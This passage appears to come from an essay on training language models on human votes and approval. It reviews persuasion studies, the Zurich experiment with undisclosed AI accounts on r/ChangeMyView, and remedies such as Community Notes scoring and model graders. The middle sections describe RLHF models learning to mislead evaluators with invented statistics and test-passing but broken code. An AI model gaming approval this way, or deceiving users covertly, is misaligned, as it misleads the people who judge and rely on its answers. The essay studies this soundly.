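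Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared imitation with selection directly, though they measured persuasion rather than votes. Language models chatted with people in the UK about political issues. The researchers measured how far each person's agreement with a statement moved on a scale from 0 to 100, relative to people who had no such conversation. They then tried to make two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, more persuasive.

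To test imitation, the researchers trained the models on 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from an earlier round. To test selection, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change somebody's mind. The system then wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. An automated fact-checker rated the claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professionals.

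| Method | Change in persuasion (points) | Change in the share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 | +4.89 |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasion | +2.32 | −2.22 |

Without imitation or choosing among replies, these models moved opinions by 7.3 points, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. Choosing replies made them about a third more persuasive. The effect of imitation was small enough to be chance. One likely reason is that many conversations were persuasive because the other person was ready to change their mind, which a model can't learn from the argument.

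The gain in accuracy from imitation is more surprising. The models in the earlier round included GPT-4o, so the smaller Llama model, at least, may have been copying a model with more knowledge. Another possible reason is that the researchers assigned the issues in that round, so the models could not stick to one area of expertise, as an engineer who writes only about bridges does.

Using a reward model to choose the replies it predicted would be most persuasive made models more persuasive, but only by 2.32 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points. The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which would account for about 0.35 points of its gain, so it must have selected for other qualities as well.

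Other methods of increasing persuasion reduced accuracy more. When the researchers instructed GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI hasn't explained what it changed between the two versions in enough detail to show why.

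The false claims seem to be a by-product of saying more rather than the reason people were persuaded. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, a conversation contained 22.1 checkable claims, of which 29.7 percent were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16 percent over all conditions. People who talked to the most persuasive systems heard roughly seven times as many false claims as average, but also three times as many true ones.

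The reward model added little to the models that companies had already trained extensively, raising their persuasiveness by an average of 0.63 points, from 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that these models give more uniform answers, which leaves the reward model less to choose between. The same loss of variety would also slow the gains in the table of repeated rounds.

### Copying arguments that won on Reddit

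University of Zurich researchers came closer to imitating popular Reddit text when they used undisclosed AI accounts to post replies on r/ChangeMyView between November 2024 and March 2025. People on this subreddit post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an abstract written while the experiment was still running, describes three ways of producing the replies. Some came from models that saw only the post. Others came from models that were also given the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's history. The rest came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on comments that had earned deltas. In each case the system wrote 16 replies, and a language model picked one to post.

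| Source of the comments | Share that earned a delta | Rank among regular users | Rank among users with many deltas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human users | 3% | | |
| GPT-4o imitating past winners | 9% | 88th percentile | 75th percentile |
| Models that saw only the post | 17% | 98th percentile | 96th percentile |
| Models that also had personal details | 18% | 99th percentile | 98th percentile |

Every comment the imitator learned from had earned a delta, but only 9 percent of its own did. Much of what made the originals succeed evidently didn't carry over, perhaps because it depended on the poster's open-mindedness or on how well the argument happened to suit that person. The imitator still did three times as well as the average human comment, while about a quarter of the most successful users did better. This roughly fits the argument above that an imitator would be better than the ordinary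 author but within the human range. The judge's choice among 16 replies probably helped it, so imitation alone might have done worse.

Models that hadn't been trained to copy Reddit users did almost twice as well as the version of GPT-4o that had, but the training may not be the reason. Their replies also came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, so the systems differed in more than the training. The results cover only 478 posts. If the three groups were about equal in size, the gap between 9 and 17 percent is about two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

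A delta is also weak evidence of correctness. The subreddit requires every direct reply to a post to challenge the poster's view, so the AI accounts argued against whatever people had posted, true or false. Their comments earned more than 10,000 karma. Anyone who collected popular comments from the subreddit in those months would have mistaken some of them for successful human writing.

The university's ethics committee approved the experiment, and a researcher checked every comment for harmful content before it was posted. The researchers argued that earlier persuasion studies relied on paid participants who knew they were being observed, which could distort the results. But the posters had not agreed to take part. They had come to discuss their opinions with other people, and some received arguments that a machine had tailored to its guesses about their ethnicity and politics. The researchers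 planned to tell the community only after the experiment ended.

The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* calls the experiment unauthorized and counts 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7 percent. That is lower than the rates in the abstract, possibly because its larger comment count includes follow-up replies and comments on posts that their authors later deleted. It is still well above the 3 percent rate for human comments.

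### Against debate champions and professional canvassers

The best human persuaders indicate how persuasive a perfect imitator could be. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited several groups of them and had either a human persuader or an AI system discuss UK policy with strangers by text. The AI systems were ordinary commercial models instructed to argue from information, and the strangers were not told whether they were talking to a person.

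The humans had good reasons to try. The researchers chose one group by running a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 online workers and inviting roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and competed for a top prize of £1,000, and the researchers paid for about eight hours of preparation. Afterwards, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said in their place.

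| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament works much like a vote threshold for people. Its winners were more persuasive than the random workers, although they also had more practice and better pay. A model that matched the winners or the debaters would shift opinions by about 7 to 10 points. The highest estimate for any individual was 9.9, while the AI systems averaged 13.9 on the same measure, so faithfully imitating these people would not have produced the AI systems' lead.

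The AI systems' lead over the coached debaters came from length and speed. The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the same length and pace, it was only about as persuasive as the debaters. An imitator that copied the debaters' short messages as well as their arguments would lose the AI's lead.

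Training on votes could restore it. Wen and colleagues cite work by Singhal et al. in which a reward model trained on Stack Exchange upvotes led a language model to write long answers of lower quality. This is evidence for one link between votes and the kind of persuasion that beat the debaters.

The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when held to human length. Across the study's 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89 percent of the differences in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims explained 75 percent. People could barely tell which persuaders were unreliable. A persuader's share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to the impression that the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Some AI models were more accurate on average than the humans, and others were much less accurate.

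Persuasion also affected how much people gave to charity. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers had to use a text chat with copying and pasting disabled, which isn't how they usually work, and they may well do better in person.

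After 5 to 10 months, the average opinion shift produced by the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

None of the AI systems in these trials learned specifically from upvoted text, although their general training data may well have included plenty of it. The Zurich imitator came closest, but it learned from deltas, and normally only the person being persuaded can judge whether a delta is deserved. The trials therefore show that a machine can be more persuasive than the best people in text conversations, but not that imitating the most upvoted people would produce such a machine.

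### Whether training on approval makes answers more correct

Political questions seldom have a single right answer, so the persuasion trials can't show whether pursuing approval makes a model more competent. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) chose tasks whose answers could be checked for *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

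The researchers first trained the models to imitate good examples, then used reinforcement learning with a reward meant to resemble human approval. For the stories, the reward came from a model that had learned either from people's preferences between chatbot answers or from earlier evaluators' verdicts on such arguments. For programs, the models were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators usually tried only a couple of simple tests. Then 35 readers judged the story answers, with three minutes for each question, and 10 students of computing or electronics judged the programs, with ten minutes for each.

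| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The proportion of correct answers hardly changed. The story models learned to support wrong choices with invented statistics and more consistent arguments, and the programming model wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed others. On this evidence, training on approval made the models more persuasive without making them more competent.

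But the story experiment had a serious flaw. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut each story to a few hundred tokens, although the stories averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o judged the remaining text insufficient to answer the question in 86 to 88 percent of cases. The model that wrote the answers therefore usually couldn't know which choice was right. The reward model couldn't tell either, because it didn't see the story at all, so training could only teach the first model to argue convincingly.

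Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general chatbot preferences, but gave both models the full story and used the newer Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they truncated the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing, so access to the full story accounts for most of the gain. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators.

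According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the missing information on the grounds that real evaluators often can't read everything either. This is a fair defence of withholding it from the judge, because people who vote on an answer about a long book have rarely read the book. It is a weaker defence of hiding the story from the model that had to answer, since a developer would normally supply it. The programming result has not been re-examined in the same way. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and the programs had a tight length limit, which might explain why they were hard to read.

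Rewarding a model for approval can make it either more competent or merely more persuasive. Being right is a good way to earn approval if the model can find the right answer and the judge can recognise it. Otherwise, the model can earn approval only through persuasion.

### Strength at work that somebody can check

Current models write working software and solve hard mathematical problems, including some that most of the people in their training data could not solve. An imitator that had only learned to sound like the most upvoted programmers could not do this, which is evidence against the prediction of "persuasion instead of competence."

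Training on verified outcomes is a natural explanation. Software can run a program against its tests or check a formal proof, and a developer can reward the model only when the check succeeds. The last row of the table of repeated rounds shows this case, in which selection raises correctness above the authors' level but leaves appeal unchanged. As a check on their method, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of imitated human approval. The models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

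It is difficult to judge from outside how much of commercial models' strength comes from such training, because their developers don't publish the details. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the methods as opaque. Wen and colleagues' control shows the effect in small models on narrow tasks. Larger size, more varied text and tools that let a model test its own work could also contribute. Still, copying people's solutions can't teach a model to solve problems those people couldn't solve, so something other than plain imitation must be part of the explanation.

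A model can surpass the people it imitates in both persuasion and competence, and which gain is larger depends on the subject. The prediction that it will surpass them in competence fits mathematics and thoroughly tested programming best, but only for what the tests cover. Rewarding an imitator for code that runs would miss security flaws, just as Stack Overflow voters did when they approved code with its certificate checks switched off.

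Questions about a document fit it too, if the judge has the document and time to read it. A confident answer about a book the judge hasn't read is closer to the Wen experiment as originally run. Popular history on a general forum probably resembles that situation more often than voters realise.

The prediction that an imitator would surpass the most-upvoted people in persuasion fits political argument, advertising and fundraising. In these fields there may be no correct answer, or nobody checks the claims, and success means persuading the audience. Machines have already outdone trained people in these fields.

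Medical, financial and personal advice can be right or wrong, but people usually find out which long after they have voted, as with the thumbs ratings for GPT-4o. Unless somebody follows up on what happened, the only signal available for training is how good the advice sounded at the time. A model selected on that signal could become more persuasive than every adviser it learned from without giving better advice than any of them.

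## What works better than a raw vote count?

Raw vote counts reflect a post's appeal, luck in who saw it, and sometimes fraud, as well as its correctness. A developer can try to correct the count for the other factors, or count only agreement between people who usually disagree. The developer can also replace the votes with another measure, such as tests, expert ratings or a language model's ratings, or keep the votes as labels without using them to filter the data.

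### Correcting for who saw what

The mildest correction is to compare only posts that had similar chances of being seen, as a Stanford team did by matching Reddit comments on timing. Liu and colleagues correct for the same problem with a formula that adjusts for an answer's position on the page.

If fairer comparisons removed half of the variance that noise adds to scores in the vote model, the top 1 percent of posts would average +0.94 for correctness instead of +0.80. Their appeal would also rise, from +1.60 to +1.88, because the correction measures the audience's preferences more precisely without changing them. Where true answers tend to be unwelcome (a correlation of −0.6), average correctness would fall from −0.16 to −0.20. Correcting for exposure therefore makes sense on a technical site whose voters care about correctness, but may backfire elsewhere.

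### Weighting voters by their record

If some voters are known to be right more often, their votes should count for more. For independent voters choosing between two answers, the best weight is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the voter's chance of being right. A voter who is right 90 percent of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60 percent of the time gets 0.4. If one 90 percent voter and two 60 percent voters vote on a question, a simple majority is right 79 percent of the time. With the weights, the better voter always outvotes the other two, so the group is right 90 percent of the time.

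It is hard to find out how often each voter is right (p). Measuring this fairly requires questions with known answers, but a forum's reputation points record past approval. The points still carry some information, since Stack Overflow's most trusted users wrote insecure answers somewhat less often than others did. Software can also estimate people's skill from how often they agree with one another, but this penalises the one person who knows that a popular belief is false.

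*Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) combines labels from eleven language models by plain majority vote. It cites earlier studies in which this method beat more elaborate ones when there were 10 to 20 fairly good annotators, because the elaborate methods fitted noise. It makes an exception for groups whose skills vary dramatically. Open forums are probably such groups, but dataset builders usually see only vote totals, so they can't weight individual votes.

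### The answer that is more popular than people expect

Neither correction helps with a misconception that most voters share. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. Their "surprisingly popular" rule picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

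Their main example is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" The capital is Harrisburg, but most people say yes, probably because they know Philadelphia as a large historic city. Suppose that 60 percent say yes, and that 90 percent would say yes if Philadelphia really were the capital. People who know both figures, but not which situation they are in, will predict something between 60 and 90 percent. The actual figure is 60, so "yes" is less popular than predicted and "no" is more popular. "No" therefore wins with 40 percent of the vote.

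The rule works because people who know that Harrisburg is Pennsylvania's capital also know that many others don't, while people who think it is Philadelphia expect nearly everyone to agree with them. According to RetailWire, only a third of a group of MIT students answered correctly, but the students had predicted that 23 percent would.

Prelec and colleagues showed that simply asking people how sure they are can't identify the correct answer in general. They used idealised versions of the Philadelphia question and of a question about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). The votes and the voters' confidence are the same for both questions, but the correct answers differ. The last row of the table is calculated from their figures.

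| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | No | Yes |
| "Yes" votes if yes were correct | 95% | 67% |
| "Yes" votes if no were correct | 67% | 17% |
| Actual "yes" votes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of "yes" votes | 81% | 42% |

Someone who answers yes to the Philadelphia question is two-thirds sure, and so expects about 86 percent of people to say yes (⅔ × 95 + ⅓ × 67). Someone who answers no expects 71 percent. Only these predictions distinguish the two questions.

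The rule made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority voting across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It reduced errors by 48 percent for state capitals but only 14 percent for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted votes close to an even split, so their predictions provided little useful information.

The artworks also show that a majority vote can count the same knowledge once per voter. Everyone knows that most art is cheap, and each voter allows for this. The average art professional had a 30 percent chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the professionals recognised it only 10 percent of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to judge a work expensive from 50 percent to about 25 percent. Something similar may happen on a forum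 when a hundred voters have all read the same popular article.

The rule can't produce knowledge that nobody in the group has, and voters can manipulate it by predicting few votes for an answer they favour. Reddit and Stack Exchange never asked their voters for predictions, so nobody can apply the rule to old votes, which is the main obstacle to using it for training data. A developer could still use it in a small survey about disputed answers.

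Language models can't simply replace the survey's participants. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) finds that the rule does worse than a majority vote when it combines models' answers and the predictions are calculated from correlations between those answers. The paper proposes an inverted version of the rule for groups of models.

The size of the majority is an underused piece of information in old votes. In the simulations in McCoy's *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd* (2018), a majority of 90 percent was right about 90 percent of the time, while a majority of 55 percent did little better than chance. More voters would not have helped, because the uncertainty came from not knowing how people would have voted if the other answer had been true. The share of votes that are upvotes may therefore be a better guide to correctness than upvotes minus downvotes, at least where people vote on whether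 something is true.

### Agreement between opposed groups

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, deals with voters who reward their own side. Users write short notes that correct or add context to a post, and other users rate the notes as helpful or not. The system does not simply count these ratings. In simplified form, it explains each one as

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

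The software estimates all these numbers from the ratings themselves, without any information about who is on the left or the right. If the same people consistently agree with one another and disagree with others, it places the two groups at opposite ends of the viewpoint scale. A note needs a high enough helpfulness score to appear, and approval from only one side counts toward its slant instead.

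Suppose 80 of 100 raters belong to one camp and 20 to the other. Note A gets approval from 90 percent of the larger camp and 10 percent of the smaller one, and note B gets approval from 70 percent of each. By a raw count, A wins with 74 approvals to 70. If the camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1, the formula gives A a helpfulness of 0.5 and a slant of 0.4, and gives B a helpfulness of 0.7 and no slant, so B wins. The size of the camps no longer affects the result. This also makes cheating harder, because fake accounts that always vote together look like a camp, so their votes mostly add slant.

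Scoring posts this way would remove one important advantage, that of agreeing with the local majority. It would still reward qualities that both camps enjoy, such as jokes, fluent writing and a confident tone, and it could reward misconceptions that both camps share.

The opposite error, leaving out true claims, is probably more common. If 95 percent of one camp and 30 percent of the other approve of a correct note, its helpfulness is about 0.63, lower than the 0.65 of a bland note that 65 percent of each camp likes. Politically awkward facts are the most likely to be left out. On a platform, waiting for raters from both sides can also delay a note until after most people have seen the post. That delay matters little for training data, because a developer can wait years for the ratings to settle, but the true claims would still be missing.

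### Running the code, checking the proof, asking an expert

For some tasks nobody needs to vote, because software can test a program or check a formal proof, and good writing does not affect the result.

*Seed-Coder* (2025) describes how ByteDance used such checks to train its code models. Its researchers first discarded files with syntax errors. Later, when they assembled examples to teach a model to follow instructions, they found that a quality filter removed many of the hardest examples, because these contained the most mistakes. So they had a model write solutions along with tests, ran both in an isolated environment, and let the model revise a failed solution until it passed or ran out of attempts. For programming-contest problems, they kept only the correct generated solutions.

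Filtering for correctness can tilt a dataset toward easy problems. Repairing failed solutions instead of discarding them is one way to avoid this. But if a model writes both the solution and the tests, it may misread the problem the same way in both. Tests written by someone else, such as a contest's organisers, are safer. Formal proofs carry a similar risk, so a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the original claim. Most code on GitHub also depends on the rest of its project, so a developer can't simply run each file on its own.

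Experts can judge nearly anything, but slowly. At 20 minutes per answer, which is within the range that Xu and colleagues' experts reported, checking LIMA's thousand examples would take about 330 hours. Checking the 17 million documents in OpenWebText2 would take 5.7 million hours, or about 2,800 working years. Expert review is therefore realistic for small sets of demonstrations and for testing faster filters, but not for pretraining data.

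### Language models as graders

Language models can grade far more text than experts can. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes using one to select educational pages from FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens of web text. The researchers had Meta's Llama 3 70B score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren. They then trained a much smaller model to predict these scores, ran it on the whole collection, and kept the pages that scored at least 3. These pages make up FineWeb-Edu, which has 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9 percent of the original. Scoring the whole collection took 6,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips.

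The researchers tested the result by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 350 billion tokens from each collection. Training on FineWeb-Edu raised the MMLU score from 33 to 37 percent and the ARC score from 46 to 57 percent. Both models trained on the same amount of text, so these gains come from the selection. However, FineWeb-Edu was selected for school material, so it has an advantage on ARC, a school science test.

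*Seed-Coder* describes a gentler filter. ByteDance's researchers had the language model DeepSeek-V2-Chat rate 222,066 code files from 0 to 10, then trained a smaller model to copy the ratings. They dropped only about the lowest-rated 10 percent of files, to preserve diversity. This fits the earlier argument that much of a filter's benefit comes from removing the worst material. It also avoids the large loss of data in the experiments with GitHub stars.

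Xie, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *CodeShell Technical Report*, selected code more strictly, using GPT-4 to grade it for correctness, readability, security and usefulness, then training a smaller model to copy the grades. Together with several other filters, this left 100 billion tokens, and they trained their model on these five times. It solved 34.3 percent of HumanEval's problems, compared with 29.4 percent for a StarCoder model of the same size. The two models differ in design as well as data, so the grader may explain only part of the difference. Xie and colleagues also warn that their selection may be inadequate for more complex programming tasks.

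### Whether a model grader brings back a taste for style

FineWeb-Edu's instructions give points for relevance to school subjects, coherence and a clear writing style. They include no criterion for factual accuracy. The grader may still mark down obvious nonsense, but a well-organised lesson with a false date meets every criterion.

The code graders' criteria cover errors, but only among many other things. *Seed-Coder*'s criteria are readability, modularity (dividing code into parts with clear purposes), clarity and reusability, and only the last includes being free of logical errors. To show that human rules of thumb are unreliable, *Seed-Coder* presents a tidy, well-commented Python function that names temperatures. The function prints "Freezing" only if the temperature is both below 0 and above 1, so it never does. The example shows that tidiness can mislead human readers, but most of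 the criteria given to the model would reward it too.

ByteDance's researchers also found direct evidence that style affected scores when they graded web pages about code. Online shops and documentation sites scored consistently higher because of their standardised formatting, while forums scored lower despite their valuable content, largely because they were less structured. The researchers compensated by setting different thresholds for different kinds of site. This doesn't remove the preference for tidy pages within each group, and neither does the OLMo team's sorting of pages within topics.

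FineWeb-Edu's selection had similar side effects. Penedo and colleagues used perplexity to measure how well their models predicted various kinds of text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Text to predict | Model trained on FineWeb | Model trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Academic papers | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Code from GitHub | 5.6 | 5.2 |
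| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets, white-aligned English | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| Tweets, African American English | 246.9 | 575.1 |

With the educational filter, the model became better at formal text and worse at informal text, and its largest decline was on a dialect that other filters also tend to remove. The filter also kept fewer pages on business, law and entertainment. The pages it dropped were not necessarily wrong, since informal text includes corrections in Reddit threads as well as jokes.

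A model grader also rewards style, though not the same style as Reddit's voters. It favours textbook-like writing over wit, which is probably an improvement for factual writing. Developers can also change what it rewards more easily, by rewriting its instructions. For the examples that taught its models to follow instructions, ByteDance had a model grade answers on correctness alone. Style may still affect those grades, because the grader has to recognise errors and the style of an answer might influence whether it does. Adding more graders may not help much, because language models make many of the same errors.

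### Labelling popularity instead of filtering on it

A developer can keep every document and label each one with its popularity, an approach called conditional training. The model learns what text with each label looks like, and users can then request text with a particular label. Unlike filtering out unpopular documents, this lets the model learn from them too.

StarCoder's developers sorted GitHub repositories into five ranges by star count (0, 1–10, 10–100, 100–1000 and more than 1000) and wrote the range in front of the code. They included this label for only a random 20 percent of files, so that the model would also work without it. The model evidently learned from some repositories with no stars, since these had their own range. Its test scores don't isolate the effect of the labels, because many other training choices also affected them.

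A programmer uses the labels by putting "more than 1000 stars" before a request, and the model writes the kind of code that followed that label in training. If it has learned the labels perfectly, it writes the same kind of code as a model trained only on repositories with that label. Requesting the top label therefore brings back the problem of selecting training data by popularity, including the loss of correctness where correct answers are unpopular.

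Labels still have two advantages. The model was trained on the unpopular code too, so it may know about a rare library and use it in the style of a popular project. That could avoid some of the harm in the star experiments, where filtering probably hurt the models by narrowing the range of code they saw. Developers can also choose the label after training, by trying each one on problems with known answers and keeping the one that gives the most correct results. If the middle range does best, they can use it without training a new model.

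The labels should be broad ranges, as StarCoder's are. If they were exact scores, someone could request a post with ten million upvotes, more than any in the model's data. The model would have to extrapolate, and might well exaggerate whatever separates popular posts from ordinary ones. Labels can also record something other than popularity, such as whether the code passed its tests. A model with both kinds of label could produce code that works without also imitating what attracts stars.

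### Matching the remedy to the task

The best choice depends on whether an answer can be checked and, if not, on why voters go wrong.

| Task | Suitable remedy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Short programs, contest problems | Tests written independently of the solution | Miss security flaws and anything else untested |
| Mathematics | Formal proof checking, or known answers | Someone must confirm that the formal statement is the intended one |
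| Code from large projects | A grader that drops the worst files, plus star labels | The grader may prefer tidy code to working code |
| Technical questions and answers | Votes corrected for exposure | Voters miss faults that don't show when they try the code |
| Facts that most people get wrong | Experts, or the surprisingly popular rule | Needs a new survey, and someone in it who knows |
| Politically disputed claims | Agreement across opposed groups | Leaves out true claims that one side rejects |
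| General web pages | A model grader with separate cut-offs for each kind of site | Favours formal writing |
| Jokes and stories | Votes corrected for exposure | Tastes differ between communities |
| Medical, financial and personal advice | Experts, or following up on results | Slow and expensive |

For jokes and stories, appeal is the goal, so votes measure nearly the right thing. Advice is the hardest to judge by votes, because people vote before they see the results of following it.

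These remedies can also be combined. Votes can help make a shortlist even if they are too unreliable to make the final choice. Suppose an expert who judges correctness perfectly has time to read ten posts and picks the best. If the ten are chosen at random, the winner has an average correctness of +1.54. If they come from the top quarter by votes, that rises to about +1.87. Where true answers are unpopular, the shortlist lowers the result only slightly, to about +1.46. LIMA used this method for its stories, which were picked by hand from the most upvoted posts on r/WritingPrompts. The shortlist must stay broad, however, because the top 1 percent by votes may contain few of the correct but unpopular answers the expert is meant to find.
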